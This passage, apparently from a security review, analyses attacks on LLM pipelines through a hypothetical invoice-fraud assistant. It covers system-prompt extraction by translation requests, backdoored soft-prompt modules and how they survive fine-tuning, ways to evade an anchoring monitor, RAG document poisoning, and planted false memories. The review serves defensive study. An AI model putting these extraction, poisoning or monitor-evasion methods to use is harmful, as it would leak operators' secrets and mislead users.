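*Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, November 2026) provides the best evidence on system prompts. The project, named Nevan, tested 363 models from OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models through one interface. The researchers gave every model the same system prompt, which contained a random 16-character code and an order never to reveal it, even through translation, riddles or games.

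The attacker was an AI agent running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with a researcher steering it. It could send any message, switch languages and respond to refusals, but it had no access to the weights. An attack succeeded if the exact code appeared in a reply.

The agent got the code out of 296 models, or 82% of the total. Excluding the 17 models that were unavailable or couldn't hold a text conversation, the share was 86%. Most of the successful attacks were simple. A single request to translate the instructions into French was enough for 116 models, and a request to rewrite them in simpler English, keeping the code as written, was enough for another 67. The agent tried French first, so these numbers don't show that it works better than other languages.

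The 50 models that kept the code include many of the newest from the leading laboratories, such as GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1. After the easier attacks ran out, about 2,700 further conversations produced only one more success. These models may therefore come close to meeting the non-extractability condition against this attacker. But the researchers tried only one attacking agent, mostly with single messages, and they note that a failed attack shows only that those techniques failed. They also counted only exact copies of the code, which would miss a partial or encoded leak. Slightly older models from the same companies, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, revealed the code.

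The study is a good test of whether a secret is safe from queries, because one leak is enough to lose it, but it is a poor measure of how often a given request would work. The code also had no stated purpose, and Zoppi Serpa and colleagues didn't test whether models are less likely to reveal something labelled as a password or a customer record.

In *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) advises developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or a security control, and to keep credentials out of it. OWASP notes that attackers can work out many of a prompt's restrictions by using the application, without seeing the exact wording. It considers a prompt leak less serious than the underlying mistake of leaving jobs such as authorisation checks to the model.

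For example, the Harlow assistant's prompt might contain the instruction "never give out an account number that changed in the last 30 days". A fraudster who learns of this rule can send the invoice and wait 31 days. The firm could instead have ordinary code compare every account number with a list that staff have confirmed by telephone. A fraudster who read that code still could not get a false number past it without also changing the list.

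### Are the weights part of the system or part of the key?

An attacker can know which language model, filter and document-ranking method the Harlow assistant uses without having the model's weights. Carlini and colleagues distinguish the two kinds of access, saying that a defender can't expect to hide how a defence works even from a black-box attacker, who by definition lacks the weights. Kerckhoffs's principle requires an analyst to give the attacker the weights only if they count as part of the system. Access to gradients needs no further assumption, because anyone with the weights and the model's code can compute them.

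An attacker can get the weights of a model whose developer has published them. If the firm downloaded its embedding model from a public site, the fraudster can download it too. The disagreement is only about closed models, which a provider runs on its own servers and customers can only query.

An analyst has good reason to count even closed weights as part of the system, because they resemble Kerckhoffs's code dictionary, a large object that is the same for every user and very hard to replace. A provider can't issue new weights after a leak as it would a new password. It has to train another model, and an attack tuned on the old model may still work on the new one if the data and methods are similar. Kerckhoffs was strict enough about such objects to reject a cipher by the Austrian colonel Fleissner because its perforated metal plate had to stay secret. He did so even though he thought the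 cipher apparently unbreakable and its users could vary the plate endlessly.

Shannon's reply, however, allows an analyst to treat anything the enemy doesn't know as part of the key, which could include a model's weights. But weights differ from a cipher key in that an attacker doesn't need to recover them exactly. An almost correct key is useless against a good modern cipher, whereas an invoice tuned on a similar model may work on the real one. The enormous number of possible weight settings therefore doesn't measure how much protection their secrecy gives.

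A better argument for the providers is that closed weights aren't widely distributed. Kerckhoffs worried about dictionaries carried into battle, and Saltzer and Schroeder about systems with many users. A file on a few well-guarded servers is easier to protect than either, though someone could still steal it. Even without the threat of poisoned invoices, providers would have reasons to guard the weights, starting with the fact that the weights are their product. A thief could also run the model without the provider's filters, logs or usage limits and fine-tune it to remove its refusals, and the provider could never recall the copy.

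These are good reasons to protect the weights, but they aren't evidence that a defence would work against someone who had them. Closed weights are best described as a guarded secret rather than a key, because they fail the replaceability condition. An analyst may still study an attacker who lacks the weights, but the security claim then depends on the provider keeping them safe, and the threat model should include that assumption. Carlini and colleagues accept that a spam filter whose attackers can't reach the model needs a different evaluation from a test of worst-case robustness.

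### A secret kept apart from the weights

A developer could also try to make leaked weights useless without a separate secret. Yan (2026), in *SpanKey*, trained neural networks to work properly only when the operator adds a secret signal to their internal calculations. The operator holds a secret matrix B. For each use of the network, software draws random coefficients α, computes a key k = αᵀB, and changes the network's internal values h to

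h′ = h ⊙ (1 + γ tanh(k))

where ⊙ means multiplying element by element and γ sets the strength of the signal. During training, the network learns to answer normally when k comes from B and to choose a "reject" option when it doesn't. On a standard set of small photographs, one network classified 90.3% correctly with valid keys and rejected every image with invalid ones.

Yan then attacked a smaller network that reads handwritten digits. When an attacker who had the weights but not B ran the network without a key, it rejected 99.2% of images. But the attacker, still without B, could replace the last layer with one that had no reject option and fine-tune the network on 50 labelled images, which raised accuracy to 97.9%. A new network trained on the same 50 images reached only 64.8%, so the stolen weights were still valuable.

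SpanKey also has trouble meeting either of Carlini and colleagues' conditions. The network learns to accept keys from one particular B, so changing B would presumably require more training. The coefficients α change every time, but this gives no protection once an attacker knows B, because any α then gives a valid key. Yan does not claim cryptographic security, and acknowledges that unlimited queries might allow an attacker to estimate the set of valid keys. Yan therefore proposes limiting the number of queries.

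SpanKey controls who can use a model, so even a perfect version wouldn't stop the Harlow fraud. The firm's own assistant would always supply a valid key, and the model would read the false invoice as usual.

### Secrecy as an extra cost to the attacker

Kerckhoffs's principle doesn't oblige a firm to publish anything. In *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, Petitcolas (2023) says that designers should treat everything but the key as public. A firm can therefore test its assistant as if the attacker knew the details and still keep them secret. Saltzer and Schroeder record that some people, especially those used to military security, preferred this approach. These people agreed that a mechanism shouldn't depend on attackers' ignorance, but argued that a secret design makes an attack more expensive and more likely to be detected. The wiki article *Kerckhoffs' Principle* gives the example of British codebreakers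 in the Second World War, whose work on the German Enigma machine was held up because they didn't know how its keyboard connected to its rotors.

The same could be true of an LLM pipeline. Suppose each false invoice succeeds with probability p, and each one that fails has a probability r of alerting the firm, which then stops the fraud. The attacker's chance of succeeding before the firm notices is:

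P = p / (1 − (1 − p)(1 − r))

If r is 5% and a fraudster who knows which embedding model the firm uses succeeds half the time, P is about 95%. If a fraudster who doesn't know succeeds with only one invoice in 20, P falls to about 51%. These numbers are invented, but they show how secrecy can help even when each attempt carries only a small risk of detection.

They also show why a security claim shouldn't depend on it. If a former employee or a supplier mentions the embedding model's name, the attacker's chance goes back to 95%, and the firm may not know that anything has changed. Secrecy also hurts the defender, since fewer outsiders can look for mistakes in the design. Petitcolas argues more generally that every secret is a possible point of failure, so a system should have few secrets and they should be easy to replace. A security analysis of the Harlow assistant should therefore report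 the 95% figure, and the firm can keep the model's name secret as an extra precaution.

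## What did the study that compared frozen and trojaned settings find?

BadSKP, a May 2026 study of poisoned knowledge graphs by Lyu and colleagues, introduced an attack of the same name. On the system they tested most, an attacker who could only edit the graph made the language model refuse at least 93% of questions about a chosen subject. An attacker who also supplied one of the system's components did about as well, and in one case worse.

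### A pipeline that uses each graph twice

The main victim system was *G-Retriever* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2024). For each question, it finds the nodes and links in a graph whose text is closest in meaning to the question and joins them into a small connected subgraph. On WebQSP, a benchmark of real user questions, this step cuts the average graph from 1,371 nodes to 18.

The subgraph then reaches the language model by two routes. Software writes it out as a plain list of nodes and links. A graph encoder also turns it into a soft prompt, which is a vector that the pipeline places in front of the text as if it were one more word:

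p = M( mean over nodes v in S of g(v, S) )

Here S is the subgraph, and g(v, S) is the graph encoder's vector for node v, which depends on the text of the node and its neighbours. The projector M is a small network that converts the average into the format of the language model's word vectors. The model receives p, then the list, then the question. The developer trains g and M so that the model answers correctly, but does not change the model's own weights.

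If the Harlow assistant worked this way, the model would read Harlow's account number in the list and also receive a vector computed from Harlow's entry and the entries around it. Anyone who edited that entry would change both.

G-Retriever seemed to benefit from both its graph encoder and its text. Its first answer was right for about 70% of WebQSP questions, but this fell to 55% without the graph encoder and 57% without the text. He et al. concluded that the two complement each other.

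The second system that Lyu and colleagues attacked, GNP (Graph Neural Prompting), also combines text with a soft prompt, but it gathers its subgraph by expanding outwards from the entity in the question.

### Hidden instructions and "semantic anchoring"

Lyu and colleagues first tried a simple attack on ten questions about Cornell University. They added a request for someone's personal information to Cornell's text in the graph. Models with safety training tend to refuse such requests, and the attacker hopes the model will refuse the original question too. Three systems that pass the graph to the model only as text did refuse. G-Retriever and GNP ignored the request and correctly named two newspapers associated with Cornell.

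To find out why, they varied the text and the soft prompt separately in G-Retriever:

| Soft prompt | Clean text | Text with the hidden request |
|---|---|---|
| None, random numbers or all zeros | Finds no newspapers | Refuses |
| Computed from the clean graph | Names two newspapers | Names two newspapers |
| Computed from the graph with the request | Not reported | Names two newspapers |

Their explanation is "semantic anchoring". Let h be the language model's internal state at the point where it starts to write its answer. They define an anchoring margin

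m(h) = S_Q(h) − S_C(h)

where S_Q(h) is the average similarity between h and the words of the question that are closest to it, and S_C(h) is the same for the words of the hidden request. Their hypothesis is that a soft prompt with relevant content raises m(h), so that the model keeps to the question. Over the ten questions, adding the soft prompt did raise the similarity between h and the question's words (p = 0.004).

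A working soft prompt protected the model in these cases, but the experiment doesn't show that the protection came from what the soft prompt contained about Cornell, and later evidence suggests that it may not have. In *On the Token Collapse Phenomenon in Textual Graph Soft Prompting*, Di Francesco, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested G-Retriever on three benchmarks and found that it produces almost the same soft prompt for every graph. The cosine similarity between soft prompts for different inputs was between 0.985 and 0.998, where 1 means that they point in exactly the same direction. Swapping in a soft prompt from a different graph lowered the score by about one percentage point at most, too little to distinguish from noise. A fixed vector trained without any graph did at least as well as the soft prompts made from graphs.

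Replacing the soft prompt with zeros, however, lowered scores by 60 to 82 points. An all-zero vector was one of Lyu and colleagues' controls, and in their table it made the model fail on the Cornell question even when the text was clean. Their controls therefore compare a working system with a broken one. A better control would have been a soft prompt computed from a graph about another subject, such as Chicago. If G-Retriever still named the newspapers with that soft prompt, the protection would be a general effect of the trained vector rather than a result of "anchoring" to the question. Lyu and colleagues also found that the clean graph and the graph with the hidden request gave nearly identical similarity patterns, as expected if the soft prompt barely depends on the graph.

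Di Francesco and colleagues didn't test any attacks, and they warn that small differences between nearly identical soft prompts can still matter. With a different language model, swapping graphs lowered performance on one benchmark by 4.5 points, even though the soft prompts were just as similar. An attacker who tunes the graph may also be able to change the soft prompt much more than ordinary graphs do.

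### What the attacker can do and know

In Lyu and colleagues' main experiments, the attacker picks a trigger entity, such as Cornell, and wants the model to mishandle questions about it while answering all others normally. The experiments tested two goals: denial of service, in which the model refuses to answer, and "irrelevant answer", which covers off-topic and misleading replies. Neither would be enough for the Harlow fraudster, who needs the model to give one particular account number. Lyu and colleagues didn't test whether the attack can produce a chosen false answer.

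In both settings the attacker can:

- add a suffix of up to 50 tokens to the trigger entity's text;
- attach up to 15 new nodes to the trigger entity, each with its own suffix of up to 50 tokens.

The attacker can't change the language model's weights or intercept users' questions. In the trojaned setting, the attacker also supplies the soft-prompt module (the graph encoder and projector), which the victim fine-tunes on clean data before use.

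Fifteen nodes is a lot for this system. In Lyu and colleagues' formal description, the new nodes are added to the subgraph after retrieval, so the retriever doesn't have to select them. If an average WebQSP subgraph has 18 nodes, adding 15 gives 33, of which the attacker has written or edited 16. The soft prompt is computed from an average over the nodes, so the attacker would influence nearly half of that average. Lyu and colleagues found that the ASR rose steadily as they increased the number of added nodes from 0 to 20. An attacker whose nodes had to be retrieved might get fewer of them into the subgraph and succeed less often.

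The attacker has white-box knowledge in both settings, so any difference between them can't be due to one attacker knowing more. Lyu and colleagues call this a "worst-case security analysis" and don't claim that every real system would give an attacker so much access.

They justify the assumption of full access by Kerckhoffs's principle, but they cite Carlini and Wagner (2016), *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, for it rather than Kerckhoffs. Carlini and Wagner defend the assumption differently. They argue that attackers don't need full access, because someone who can only query a model can train a substitute, attack the substitute, and use the result against the original. In their tests of how well attacks transfer, images of digits that they had altered to fool an ordinary network also fooled a network with a well-known defence, and did so every time once the alterations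 were strong enough.

That argument depends on attacks transferring, but Lyu and colleagues ran no transfer or black-box tests. A fraudster without the firm's soft-prompt module could train one and tune the poisoned nodes against it, but the study doesn't indicate how well those nodes would work on the firm's version.

### The two objectives

An ASR is a count of successes and failures, so it gives an attacker no gradient to follow. Lyu and colleagues use a smoother substitute, the backdoor loss:

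L_bd = −cos(h, h_adv)

The vector h_adv is a target for the model's internal state, h, and the loss is lowest when the two point in the same direction. For refusals, the target is the average state the model reaches on prompts it reliably refuses. For irrelevant answers, it is the exact opposite of the state the model reaches on the clean input.

In the frozen setting, the attacker chooses only the changes d to the graph, from the set Δ of changes listed above. The soft-prompt module keeps its clean parameters θ⁰:

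min over d ∈ Δ of [ mean over q of L_bd(q, d; θ⁰) ]

In the trojaned setting, the attacker also chooses the module's parameters θ′:

min over d ∈ Δ and θ′ of [ mean over q of ( α L_bd + β L_cln + γ L_aln ) ]

The weights α, β and γ set the importance of each term. L_cln is the ordinary training loss on clean questions, −log P(correct answer). Without it, the attacker could produce a module that refuses everything, and the victim would throw it away. The frozen attacker doesn't need this term because the module already works.

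L_aln helps the backdoor to survive the victim's fine-tuning:

L_aln = 1 − cos(∇L_cln, ∇L_bd)

Each gradient ∇L shows how a small change in the module's parameters would change that loss. When the victim takes a small training step of size λ to reduce L_cln, the backdoor loss changes by approximately

−λ ‖∇L_cln‖ ‖∇L_bd‖ cos(∇L_cln, ∇L_bd)

The victim's own training makes the backdoor slightly stronger if the two gradients point in similar directions (a positive cosine), and removes it if they point in opposite directions. The approximation holds only for small steps, and the victim's data may give different gradients from the attacker's.

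An earlier study with an overlapping team gives the idea some support. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in language models and then fine-tuned the models on clean examples of the same task. With an ordinary trigger, the cosine between the gradients was 0.20 and the attack success rate fell from 100% to 70%. With a trigger chosen to align the gradients, the cosine was 0.60 and the attack success rate stayed at 100%.

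BadSKP approaches both problems indirectly, because the attacker has to write words but the soft prompt depends on the vectors that come from those words. Changing one word in one node also has little effect on an average over many nodes. Lyu and colleagues therefore first find node vectors that would move the model's state towards the target, and then look for text whose encoding comes close to those vectors. A small language model limits the search to words that fit what comes before, so that the text reads fairly naturally. They handle one node at a time. In the trojaned setting, they then keep the text fixed and train the module with the three-part loss.

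### Forced refusals

Lyu and colleagues used two trigger entities for each of two benchmarks, WebQSP and the harder ComplexWebQuestions, which their abstract counts as "four datasets". They collected 300 questions per trigger and counted an attack as successful if the reply contained a typical refusal phrase.

For comparison, they ran two attacks designed for text alone. One adds a handwritten instruction to each poisoned node, and the other, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), uses the model's gradients to search for an effective string of tokens. The table shows the ASR for refusals with LLaMA2-7B as the language model:

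| System and setting | Attack | Switzerland | Chicago | Joe Biden | Cornell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Retriever, frozen | BadSKP | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| | Better text-only attack | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| G-Retriever, trojaned | BadSKP | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| | Better text-only attack | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GNP, frozen | BadSKP | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| | Better text-only attack | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 |

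The trojaned figures were measured after the victim's clean fine-tuning. Lyu and colleagues tested the trojaned setting only on G-Retriever, so there are no trojaned figures for GNP. In the frozen setting, G-Retriever's accuracy on other questions fell by two to four percentage points, which a user would be unlikely to notice.

The attack also worked in the frozen setting with other language models of about the same size. The ASR for refusals was 0.81 with LLaMA3-8B, 0.80 with Mistral-8B and 1.00 with Qwen3-8B. The text-only attacks scored zero on these models, except that GCG reached 0.55 on LLaMA3-8B.

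Changing the graph encoder made a bigger difference to the text-only attacks:

| Graph encoder | BadSKP | Handwritten instruction | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GCN | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| CGCNN | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.00 |
| Graph Transformer | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.00 |

The handwritten instruction failed completely with only one of the four encoders. The GAT figures match those for Chicago in the main results, so the main experiments probably used GAT. But He and colleagues used the Graph Transformer in their experiments with G-Retriever. With that encoder, the handwritten instruction, which anyone could write, caused refusals 44% of the time, and BadSKP's advantage shrank from 100 points to 26. Soft prompts therefore seem to protect against hidden instructions with some encoders but not others.

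It is also unclear how much of BadSKP's success comes through the soft prompt, because the language model also reads the attacker's suffixes as text. GCG's low scores suggest that tuned text isn't enough by itself, but GCG searches for different text with a different objective. Lyu and colleagues could have settled this by testing BadSKP's poisoned text with a clean soft prompt, and clean text with BadSKP's soft prompt. They report such a test only for the simple hidden request.

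### Irrelevant answers

For this goal, BadSKP's ASR in the frozen setting was between 0.88 and 1.00 on G-Retriever and between 0.80 and 0.91 on GNP, which looks as strong as its results for refusals. However, the text-only attacks scored between 0.33 and 0.88, and one of them tied with BadSKP on GNP when the trigger was Chicago. With the Graph Transformer, both text-only attacks beat BadSKP, scoring 0.81 and 0.77 against its 0.70.

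Lyu and colleagues don't report how often the systems gave irrelevant answers without an attack. It also isn't clear what they counted as success, because they define it as a target string appearing in the reply but say elsewhere that the goal of causing irrelevant answers has no fixed target string. If they counted any wrong answer, the score without an attack could be substantial. G-Retriever answered 55% to 73% of ordinary questions correctly, so that score would be roughly 27% to 45%. The handwritten instruction's score of 0.33 for Chicago might then mean that it had almost no effect.

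This problem affects refusals less. The text-only attacks often scored exactly zero, so these systems evidently don't normally refuse such questions.

### Why the stronger attacker did not always score higher

For refusals on G-Retriever, the average ASR was 0.97 in the frozen setting and 0.96 in the trojaned setting. With Cornell as the trigger, the ASR fell from 0.97 to 0.87. The trojaned attacker did worse even though it has every option that the frozen attacker has here.

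One reason is that the two attackers faced different victims. The frozen attacker tuned the poisoned nodes against θ⁰, the exact module that would answer the questions. The trojaned attacker tuned them before the victim fine-tuned the trojaned module θ′ into U(θ′). A fairer comparison would have had the frozen attacker face U(θ⁰), a clean module that the victim fine-tuned after the attacker finished the poisoned nodes. Clean fine-tuning can weaken an attack substantially. Cui and colleagues measured a 30-point loss for an ordinary backdoor, although BadSKP's alignment term should reduce the damage.

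The trojaned attacker also has to maintain clean accuracy, which Lyu and colleagues gave the largest weight in its loss, whereas the frozen attacker's loss covers only the backdoor. They fixed the poisoned text before training the module, so they may have missed better combinations of the two. Having more options makes the best possible attack stronger, but a search can easily fail to find that attack.

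There was also little room for improvement, since three of the four frozen scores were already 0.97 or higher. Some of the difference could be due to chance. If each figure is based on 300 questions, the standard error for 0.87 is about two percentage points, so the choice of questions alone probably doesn't explain a ten-point drop. Variation between training runs might explain it, but Lyu and colleagues give only one figure for each case and no measure of spread.

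For irrelevant answers, the paper's table does show an advantage for the trojaned attacker, with an ASR of 1.00 for all four triggers (the text reports this for three of the four). But the trojaned module may have been worse in general. With Switzerland as the trigger, its accuracy was 0.43 even before the graph was poisoned, compared with 0.68 for the clean module in the frozen setting. A victim who compared the two modules could notice the difference.

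Lyu and colleagues don't report results for the trojaned attack without the alignment term, or for an attacker who supplies the module but leaves the graph alone, so it is hard to say what control of the module contributed. The text-only attacks also scored zero on the trojaned module, so for refusals the backdoor seems to need the specially tuned nodes and not just any instruction in the graph.

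### A text filter and a proposed monitor

Lyu and colleagues also tested a filter that removes any node whose text has high perplexity. Such filters are good at catching the nonsense strings some attacks produce. BadSKP's suffixes read more naturally, and most apparently passed the filter. With the filter in place, the ASR for refusals on G-Retriever in the frozen setting was 0.79 for Switzerland, 0.92 for Chicago and 0.97 for Cornell.

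The filter reduced the system's accuracy more than it reduced the attack's success. In the same experiments, accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 0.51–0.71 to 0.20–0.45. Lyu and colleagues suggest that the filter removed legitimate nodes whose text was short or structured and didn't read like a normal sentence. Many entries in a firm's records, such as "account ending 4471", would fit that description.

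The trojaned results don't fit this explanation well. Adding the filter hardly changed accuracy in that setting, though it should have removed the same honest nodes. The ASR for Cornell even rose, from 0.87 to 0.96. Removing honest nodes could give the attacker's nodes more weight in the average, or the two figures could come from different training runs. Lyu and colleagues don't discuss the increase.

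They propose a different defence, a monitor that checks whether the model is still "anchored" to the question. It measures the similarity between h and each word of the question, and flags the input if the highest value falls below a threshold set on clean examples. They write that it detects poisoned inputs effectively and preserves most of the system's normal performance, but they give no detection rate, false-alarm rate or ASR.

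They also did not test the monitor against an adaptive attacker. An attacker with white-box knowledge would know how the monitor computes its score and could add a term to the loss that rewards keeping the score above the threshold. For irrelevant answers, this term might conflict with the aim of moving h as far as possible from its clean state. The conflict is less obvious for refusals, since a model could refuse a question while its internal state stays close to the question's words.

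## How much can an attacker do with external data alone?

In laboratory tests, one planted document is often enough to make a pipeline give a chosen false answer, provided that the attacker knows what the user will ask about. Such an attack has to clear two hurdles. The retriever has to include the planted text among the k passages it passes to the language model, and the model then has to prefer that text to the honest passages beside it:

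P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(adopted | retrieved)

For example, even if the false Harlow invoice ranks in the top five, the other four may be genuine invoices that all give the account ending 4471.

### Five documents per question

PoisonedRAG, which Zou, Geng and colleagues released in 2024 and published in 2025, set the pattern for later work. In its black-box version, each of the five planted texts starts with the target question, which helps it rank highly, and then asserts the false answer in a short passage. The attack succeeded over 90% of the time on stores containing millions of texts. The store for Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google, holds 2.68 million texts, so five planted texts make up about 0.0002% of it.

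The same attack succeeded less often in later tests. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, measured a 62% success rate on Natural Questions. When they added more texts that gave the correct answer, the rate fell to 11% with a medium-sized addition and 3% with a large one. Most of the loss came at retrieval. The retrieval score, which equals 1 when the retriever returns all the planted texts and nothing else, fell from 0.96 to 0.48 and then 0.19.

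Some attacks held up better. The success rate of the stronger version of CorruptRAG, which presents the true answer as out of date, fell from 88% to 50% and 20%. Even so, the easiest facts to falsify are probably those that few documents state. For example, a firm may have fifty invoices from Harlow Freight but only one from a supplier it started using last week, so the new supplier's details would probably be easier to falsify.

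### One document and no access to the system

*DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) studies an attacker who can plant only one document, with a passage of at most 100 words. The attacker knows the exact question and the correct answer, but nothing about the retriever, the language model or the other documents in the store. Earlier attackers mostly avoided mentioning the correct answer, in case it led the model to use what it had learned in training. The DenialRAG attacker names the correct answer and explains it away as a common mistake.

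Across eight models and three sets of questions, DenialRAG succeeded 31% to 94% of the time, compared with 25% to 73% for PoisonedRAG with one document. Removing only the denial from the text lowered DenialRAG's average success rate on four models from 75% to 58%.

No attack was best against every model. On GPT-5.5, DenialRAG succeeded only 31% to 44% of the time, while CorruptRAG succeeded 69% to 91% of the time. On GPT-5.2, a plain instruction to give the false answer worked 91% to 99% of the time. A firm that tested its assistant with DenialRAG alone could badly underestimate the risk. However, Zhurekbay and colleagues counted any reply that contained the false answer, even if the reply rejected it, so some of these rates may be too high.

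In *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026), the attacker also knows the question, but asks a language model for the correct answer. The planted document describes invented events that supposedly made that answer obsolete, and lists authorities that supposedly endorse the new one. The attacker tests the text on their own model and revises it up to twice. The success rate was 61% to 91% on four fairly small models.

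These rates are weak evidence about large document stores. For Natural Questions, Lu and colleagues indexed only 115 to 127 clean passages and then added 100 planted documents, one for each target question. Nearly half of the store was poisoned, so the retriever was very likely to return some planted documents. For MS MARCO, a set of search-engine queries, they indexed 9,139 clean passages, and ToxicRAG's success rate was 61% to 63%.

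The MS MARCO results also show that an attack can often get its text retrieved but be much less successful at producing the false answer. With Llama 3 8B as the language model, PoisonedRAG got a planted text into the top five for 88% of questions but produced the false answer for only 37%. ToxicRAG got one into the top five for 66% and produced the false answer for 62%. The comparison is rough because Lu and colleagues drew a separate sample of questions for each attack and also counted texts planted for other questions.

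An attacker rarely knows exactly how a user will word a question, and *MIRAGE* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that they do. The attacker starts from a genuine document, such as a medical article, and changes one or more of its facts. A language model then writes questions that six kinds of reader, from novice to expert, might ask, and works some of them into the text. The attacker revises the document for up to 20 rounds, using scores from a substitute retriever and a substitute language model. The genuine document stays in the victim's store.

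Chen and colleagues ran 1,000 trials on each of three collections: biomedical literature (BioASQ), company financial reports (FinQA) and news events (TiEBe). They tested the attack with real questions that they had kept out of its construction. Their success rates cover only the trials in which the retriever returned the planted document, so the overall rate is the product of the first two rows:

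| | BioASQ | FinQA | TiEBe |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact changed: document in top five | 75.7% | 99.7% | 100% |
| One fact changed: false answer, if in top five | 78.3% | 95.8% | 74.8% |
| One fact changed: overall | 59.3% | 95.5% | 74.8% |
| Many facts changed: overall | 18.8% | 17.3% | 15.7% |

The last row is for an attacker who wants one document to falsify answers about any fact in the original. This is much harder, and MIRAGE's advantage over simpler methods shrinks. On FinQA, a one-document version of PoisonedRAG achieved an overall rate of 16.8%, almost the same as MIRAGE's 17.3%.

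Chen and colleagues also varied the attacker's priorities. When the attacker revised the text only to rank well, the BioASQ retrieval rate was 80.3%, but the model adopted the false claim in 61.4% of those cases. Giving equal weight to persuasion lowered retrieval to 75.7% but raised adoption to 78.3%, so the attack's overall success rate rose from 49% to 59%.

### How pipeline design changes the outcome

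Passing more documents to the model may not protect a firm from a false invoice. In Chen and colleagues' tests on BioASQ, increasing k from 5 to 20 documents barely changed the attack's overall success rate, which went from 59.3% to 59.7%. The adoption rate fell from 78.3% to 62.8%, but the retrieval rate rose from 75.7% to 95.1% because a planted document could now rank lower and still be retrieved. Adding correct documents to the store worked much better in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, because those documents pushed the planted ones down the ranking.

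A reranker makes the first hurdle higher. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, had a retriever select 100 candidates and a small reranker choose the final five. They had fine-tuned the reranker on ordinary data with no examples of attacks. They also added the user's question to every candidate, so that a planted text gained nothing by repeating it. On Natural Questions with Llama 3 8B and five planted texts per question, the results were:

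| Attack | No reranker | With reranker |
|---|---|---|
| Direct instruction | 67.2% | 2.4% |
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 72.6% | 34.8% |
| CorruptRAG, stronger version | 85.0% | 27.2% |
| New attack, black-box | 91.8% | 63.0% |
| New attack, reranker known | 82.2% | 72.2% |

Yang and colleagues designed the new attack after studying which texts rerankers score highly, such as direct, confident answers with no digressions. The black-box attacker only has to write in that style. An attacker who has the reranker's weights can also search for small changes in spelling or spacing that raise the text's score. On Natural Questions, these changes averaged about five characters per text, or 1.3% of its length.

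Knowing the reranker improved the attack by about nine percentage points on Natural Questions and twelve on MS MARCO. With the same language model, it made no difference on HotpotQA, where each question requires facts from two documents. Most of the improvement over PoisonedRAG therefore came from better writing, which requires no access to the victim's system.

Other defences work after retrieval. RobustRAG splits the retrieved passages into groups, has the model answer from each group separately, and combines the answers by voting. Zhurekbay and colleagues found that it cut DenialRAG's success rate on Natural Questions from 89% to 17% with Mistral 7B. Against the strongest attack in Yang and colleagues' study, it cut the rate only from 72.2% to 69.2%. The number of planted documents probably explains much of the difference. A single false document is easily outvoted, but Yang and colleagues'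 attacker planted five per question, and about four of the five passages that reached the model were false.

Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026), in *RAGuard*, tested a defence with a similar weakness. The model answers once with all k passages and then once more with each passage left out. Each passage i gets a suspicion score:

Aᵢ = (1 − sᵢ) + λ max(0, ΔHᵢ)

Here sᵢ is the similarity between the answers with and without the passage, ΔHᵢ is the drop in the model's uncertainty when the passage is removed, and λ weights the second term. The pipeline discards the most suspicious passage before giving its final answer.

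With 10% of the Natural Questions data poisoned, the defence reduced the measured attack success rate from 10.1% to zero. The retriever found the correct document as often as before, but only 26% of the time. When k is five, the defence takes six model calls per question instead of one.

A measured rate of zero does not rule out occasional successes. Kumar and colleagues tested each condition on between 33 and 190 questions that the attacker could affect. With 33 questions, an attack with a true success rate of 8% would have about a 6% chance of never succeeding. The planted texts were also simple rewrites by a language model, and Kumar and colleagues have not yet tested the defence against PoisonedRAG.

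A defence that removes one document at a time and flags any whose removal changes the answer a lot can miss two planted texts that make the same false claim. If a fraudster plants two invoices with the same account number, removing either one leaves the answer unchanged, so neither looks suspicious. The defence can also make the opposite mistake when only one honest document contains the answer. The answer changes a lot without that document, so the pipeline may discard its best evidence.

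### Poisoned memory in later sessions

A planted document can also leave a false entry in an assistant's memory, which outlasts the document. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, studied an attacker who controls a document, web page or code repository that a user asks an assistant to read. The attacker wants the assistant to save a false memory about the user, but can't see the memory store and takes no part in later conversations. There are now three hurdles:

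P(success) = P(saved) × P(retrieved | saved) × P(used | retrieved)

The attacker develops a reusable text in advance by testing it on other assistants, and can then combine it with different false memories and documents. Pulipaka and colleagues tested memories meant to change what the assistant says, such as a false brand preference, or what it does, such as where it uploads files.

For memories of the first kind, GPT-5.5 saved the false memory in 99.8% of tests and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 64.2% when the model controlled the memory. When a later request was on a related subject, a separate memory manager retrieved the false memory at least 90% of the time. GPT-5.4 then acted on it in 42% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 69%. Multiplying the three rates gives about 40% for both models, because GPT-5.4 saved the memory more often but used it less.

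Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved only 6.5% of the memories meant to change its actions, compared with 91.5% for GPT-5.5. Across the six models, the attack's overall success rate on related requests was 41% to 74% for changing what the assistant said and 3% to 66% for changing what it did. On unrelated requests, it was never above 5%. The attacker therefore needs to guess the subject of the user's request, but not its exact wording.

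Pulipaka and colleagues also tried some of their successful attacks on the companies' own websites. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 attempts, and Kimi saved it in 22 of 25. The attack can therefore work on deployed products, but these figures don't measure how often it would, because the researchers chose attacks that had already succeeded.

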